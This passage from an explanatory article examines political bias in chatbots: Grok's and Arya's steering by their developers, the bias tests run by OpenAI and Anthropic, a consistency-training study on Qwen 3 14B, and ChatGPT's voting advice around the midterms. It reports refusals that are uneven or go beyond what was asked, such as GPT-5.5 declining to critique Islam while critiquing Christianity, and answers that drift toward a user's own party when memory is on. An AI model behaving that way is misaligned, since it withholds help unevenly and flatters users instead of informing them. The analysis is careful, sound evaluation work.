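GPT more often looked up positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok more often looked up positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT tended to search for the Democratic candidate and sometimes overlooked the Republican, while Grok was more likely to look up both. Grok more often recommended the Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal, so party loyalty alone does not explain its choices.

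Grok's preference for Republicans disappeared when search was switched off, so Parikh attributed it to the search terms and sources. But the model writes its own search terms. The weights, or the hidden text of about 1,240 tokens that UA.News mentions, could have led Grok to search for crime while GPT searched for abortion. The hidden text might also explain why, without search, Grok refused to choose in 27 of the 30 races, if it contains a rule like the one that let Grok 4 ignore demands for a partisan answer.

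### Why Arya still leans left

Gab advertises its chatbot Arya as built "with Christian values and conservative principles". In the Post's test, half of Arya's answers gave only the left's arguments and almost none gave only the right's, so it was further from its advertised politics than any other model tested.

The scoring may explain part of this result. It counted opposition to conquest as left-leaning, so several of Arya's left-leaning labels may come from questions where most conservatives would agree with it. But The Decoder reports that Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one, a large gap for the scoring alone to explain.

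Arya probably runs on another developer's model and starts with that model's political lean, since a small social network is unlikely to have pretrained a competitive model from scratch. The Decoder similarly suggests that Grok gives left-leaning answers because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their outputs. If so, Grok and Arya may differ less in their starting politics than in how hard their developers tried to change them.

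Instructions can strongly shift a model's politics. In the role-play experiments described earlier, a short label was enough to make large models take right-wing authoritarian positions. But an instruction that invokes "conservative principles" is vague. A model could follow it and still defend public health care, as many conservatives outside the United States do. xAI instead corrected particular habits, such as trust in the news media, and kept changing the instructions when Musk disliked the results.

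Gab could also have fine-tuned the weights, which is not expensive. In the 2024 study that tested 24 chatbots, David Rozado trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on material from left-leaning writers and magazines such as The New Yorker, and another on material from right-leaning ones such as National Review. Each copy then scored on the intended side in political tests. The experiment showed that a single researcher could move a commercial model's politics in either direction, although GPT-3.5 is now obsolete and agreeing with questionnaire items is easier than arguing consistently for a position.

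Running Arya's underlying model without Gab's instructions would show which of these accounts is right. If its answers are much the same, the instructions do very little. If its answers are much further left, the instructions do move the model to the right, but not enough to overcome its original lean.

### Gemini and the companies that aim for balance

Most large developers say they want a balanced model, not a conservative or progressive one. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) collected their stated policies before the midterms. Google wants its tools to be "reliable, neutral, and offer a range of perspectives" on political questions. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid giving unsolicited political opinions, and OpenAI says its models should avoid politically biased behavior.

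Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers to the Post, so it follows its policy closely in form. This is a drawback when one side's case is weak or unpopular. For example, Gemini argued that conquering territory could strengthen the American economy.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their own tests. OpenAI's uses about 500 prompts written with different political slants and grades each answer for five kinds of bias. Anthropic's uses pairs of requests from opposing sides of a dispute and checks whether the model treats them alike. Declining both requests can count as equal treatment, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model is useful to either side.

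Both tests use single questions, as Timoneda points out, so they miss how a chatbot answers once it knows something about the user. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people sent the same questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, with memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. This tiny shift came from what the answers emphasized, not from their tone or sources.

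### Pressure from the US government

Developers also have a commercial reason to appear neutral. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogmas that models must not favor. The order restricts what developers intentionally build into a model's answers, so it is harder to apply to a lean that a model picks up unintentionally from its pretraining text.

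A year later, the Federal Trade Commission proposed that a company may be committing consumer fraud if it steers its chatbot toward "undisclosed ideological objectives". The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)* objects that the administration would then decide what counts as ideological. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* accepts that chatbots have leaned liberal, but warns that making them more conservative to please officials would also undermine trust in them.

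The order has had little visible effect on the models' answers. Eleven months after Trump signed it, all six models in the Post's test still gave more left-only than right-only answers.

### Training for consistency

In May 2026, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a method for reducing political bias in a model's weights. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on unequal treatment than on stated opinions. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, but when they asked about Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower, heavily qualified critique. Either answer might be defensible alone, so the bias is visible only when someone compares them.

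Their test uses 50 pairs of opposing topics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. The model has to argue for and against each, and a judge model then gives two scores. Sentiment Consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair use similar framing, based on a list of 38 techniques such as selective quotation. Helpfulness Consistency measures how directly the model did what the user asked.

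The second name is misleading because the score averages all answers and does not compare the two sides. If the three grades count as 0%, 50% and 100%, a model that half-helps everyone scores 50%, the same as one that fully helps the left and refuses the right. A high score still rules out large differences between the sides, since a model can't approach 100% without helping both.

Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen 3 14B, a fairly small open model, on about 500 prompts for each goal. For the framing prompts, they first had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. A judge placed the trained model's answer between these on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is the midpoint. The reward was

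reward = balance × usefulness

Multiplying the balance and usefulness scores keeps a model from doing well by refusing to commit to anything. For example, a vague answer that scored 1.0 for balance and 0.1 for usefulness would get 0.10, while a substantial but slightly slanted answer that scored 0.6 and 0.9 would get 0.54.

The last column of the table shows the results on Anthropic's public set of paired requests, which Phan and colleagues also ran.

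| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's paired requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen 3 14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

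The trained model beat every leading model on all three measures. The scores in the first two columns make it look better than it is, because the training rewarded much the same qualities that the test measures. The rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's requests is better evidence, since those prompts look quite different from the training prompts.

Gemini gave both sides in nearly all its answers to the Post, but its framing of opposing topics was only slightly more consistent than GPT-5.5's, so mentioning both sides is evidently easier than treating them alike. Among the leading models, Grok 4.3 did worst on both framing and Anthropic's requests, while the related Grok 4.1 Fast had the most consistent framing. If SpaceXAI was trying to make Grok more neutral, it made Grok less neutral instead.

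The method treats the midpoint between Gemini's left-leaning and right-leaning answers as balanced. If the right-leaning answers are milder, that midpoint is left of center, and the model will learn to aim for it. Phan and colleagues checked the quality of such answers from several models before choosing Gemini, but they did not compare them with answers written by people.

### Whether the values change or only the answers

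A model could learn to sound balanced and still keep the same underlying preferences. Phan and colleagues checked for this with two indirect tests from *Utility Engineering*. In the first, the model repeatedly chooses between outcomes that affect different groups of people, and the researchers calculate how many lives in one group it would trade for a life in another. They don't mention balance or ask the model for an argument when presenting the choices.

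Before training, Qwen valued the lives of every non-white group less than white lives. After training, its valuations were much closer to equal. Its valuations of religions, public figures and political orientations also moved closer to equal. On the paper's logarithmic measure, the distance from equal treatment fell by between 24% and 67%, depending on the category.

In the second test, the model chose between US policy proposals, and the effect was much weaker. Phan and colleagues describe the trained model's preferences as more centrist but within the same range as before. They had not aimed to change which policies the model favors. Together, the tests suggest that the training changed more than the style of the answers and made the model treat groups more equally, but left most of its policy preferences in place.

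Instructions seem to have a shallower effect. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions, the models framed their answers more consistently, apparently partly by saying less. The answers also became less helpful, and the average of the consistency and helpfulness scores stayed about the same.

ChatGPT's voting advice suggests that some restraint comes from outside the model's weights. In the last days before the midterms, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers (0.3%). About a week later, it did so in 34 of 616 (5.5%). According to CITP Blog, ChatGPT cited Democracy Works, OpenAI's official source of election information, in 78% of its answers to questions asking for voting advice before the vote, and in none afterward. A likely explanation is that OpenAI had special arrangements for the election and then removed them. The change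 in wording from "should I vote" to "should I have voted" may also have contributed, since advice about a past election can't influence it.

Once the restraint weakened, most of the recommendations were for Democrats. This matches what GPT-6.1 Sol did when Convovo forced it to choose. It also matches the earlier ratings, which tended to place even GPT-5.5's two-sided answers left of center. OpenAI's efforts at neutrality have changed ChatGPT's usual answers more than its choices when it has to pick.

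### What the uneven results mean for the intelligence explanation

xAI moved Grok to the right on most questions about economics and government with a few sentences of instructions. That should have been difficult if greater capability made left-leaning values hard to remove. A defender of the intelligence explanation can answer that Grok was playing a part, and that its own values reappeared without the instructions or the search engine. The neutral answers of the business version and the three Democrats that Grok 4.7 chose without search are consistent with this reply.

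The default positions of Grok and Arya fit the training explanation equally well. If Grok learned from the same web pages as its competitors, and perhaps from their answers, removing its instructions should leave a model much like theirs. Grok's default position is therefore poor evidence for either side, and so is Arya's.

Changes to the weights are harder for the defender to dismiss as acting, but the evidence on them comes from weaker models. Rozado used GPT-3.5, and Qwen 3 14B is far less capable than Grok 4.7 or GPT-6.1 Sol. Phan and colleagues were also moving their model toward balance, which a defender could accept as an improvement in its reasoning. Nobody has published an experiment that fine-tunes one copy of a leading model toward the left and another toward the right, with equal amounts of text of equal quality, and tests both without instructions or search. If the right-leaning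 copy needed much more training to move the same distance, or slid back on topics that the training had left out, the model's intelligence might be the cause. The pretraining text could have the same effect, though, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes and see whether the difference grew with model size.
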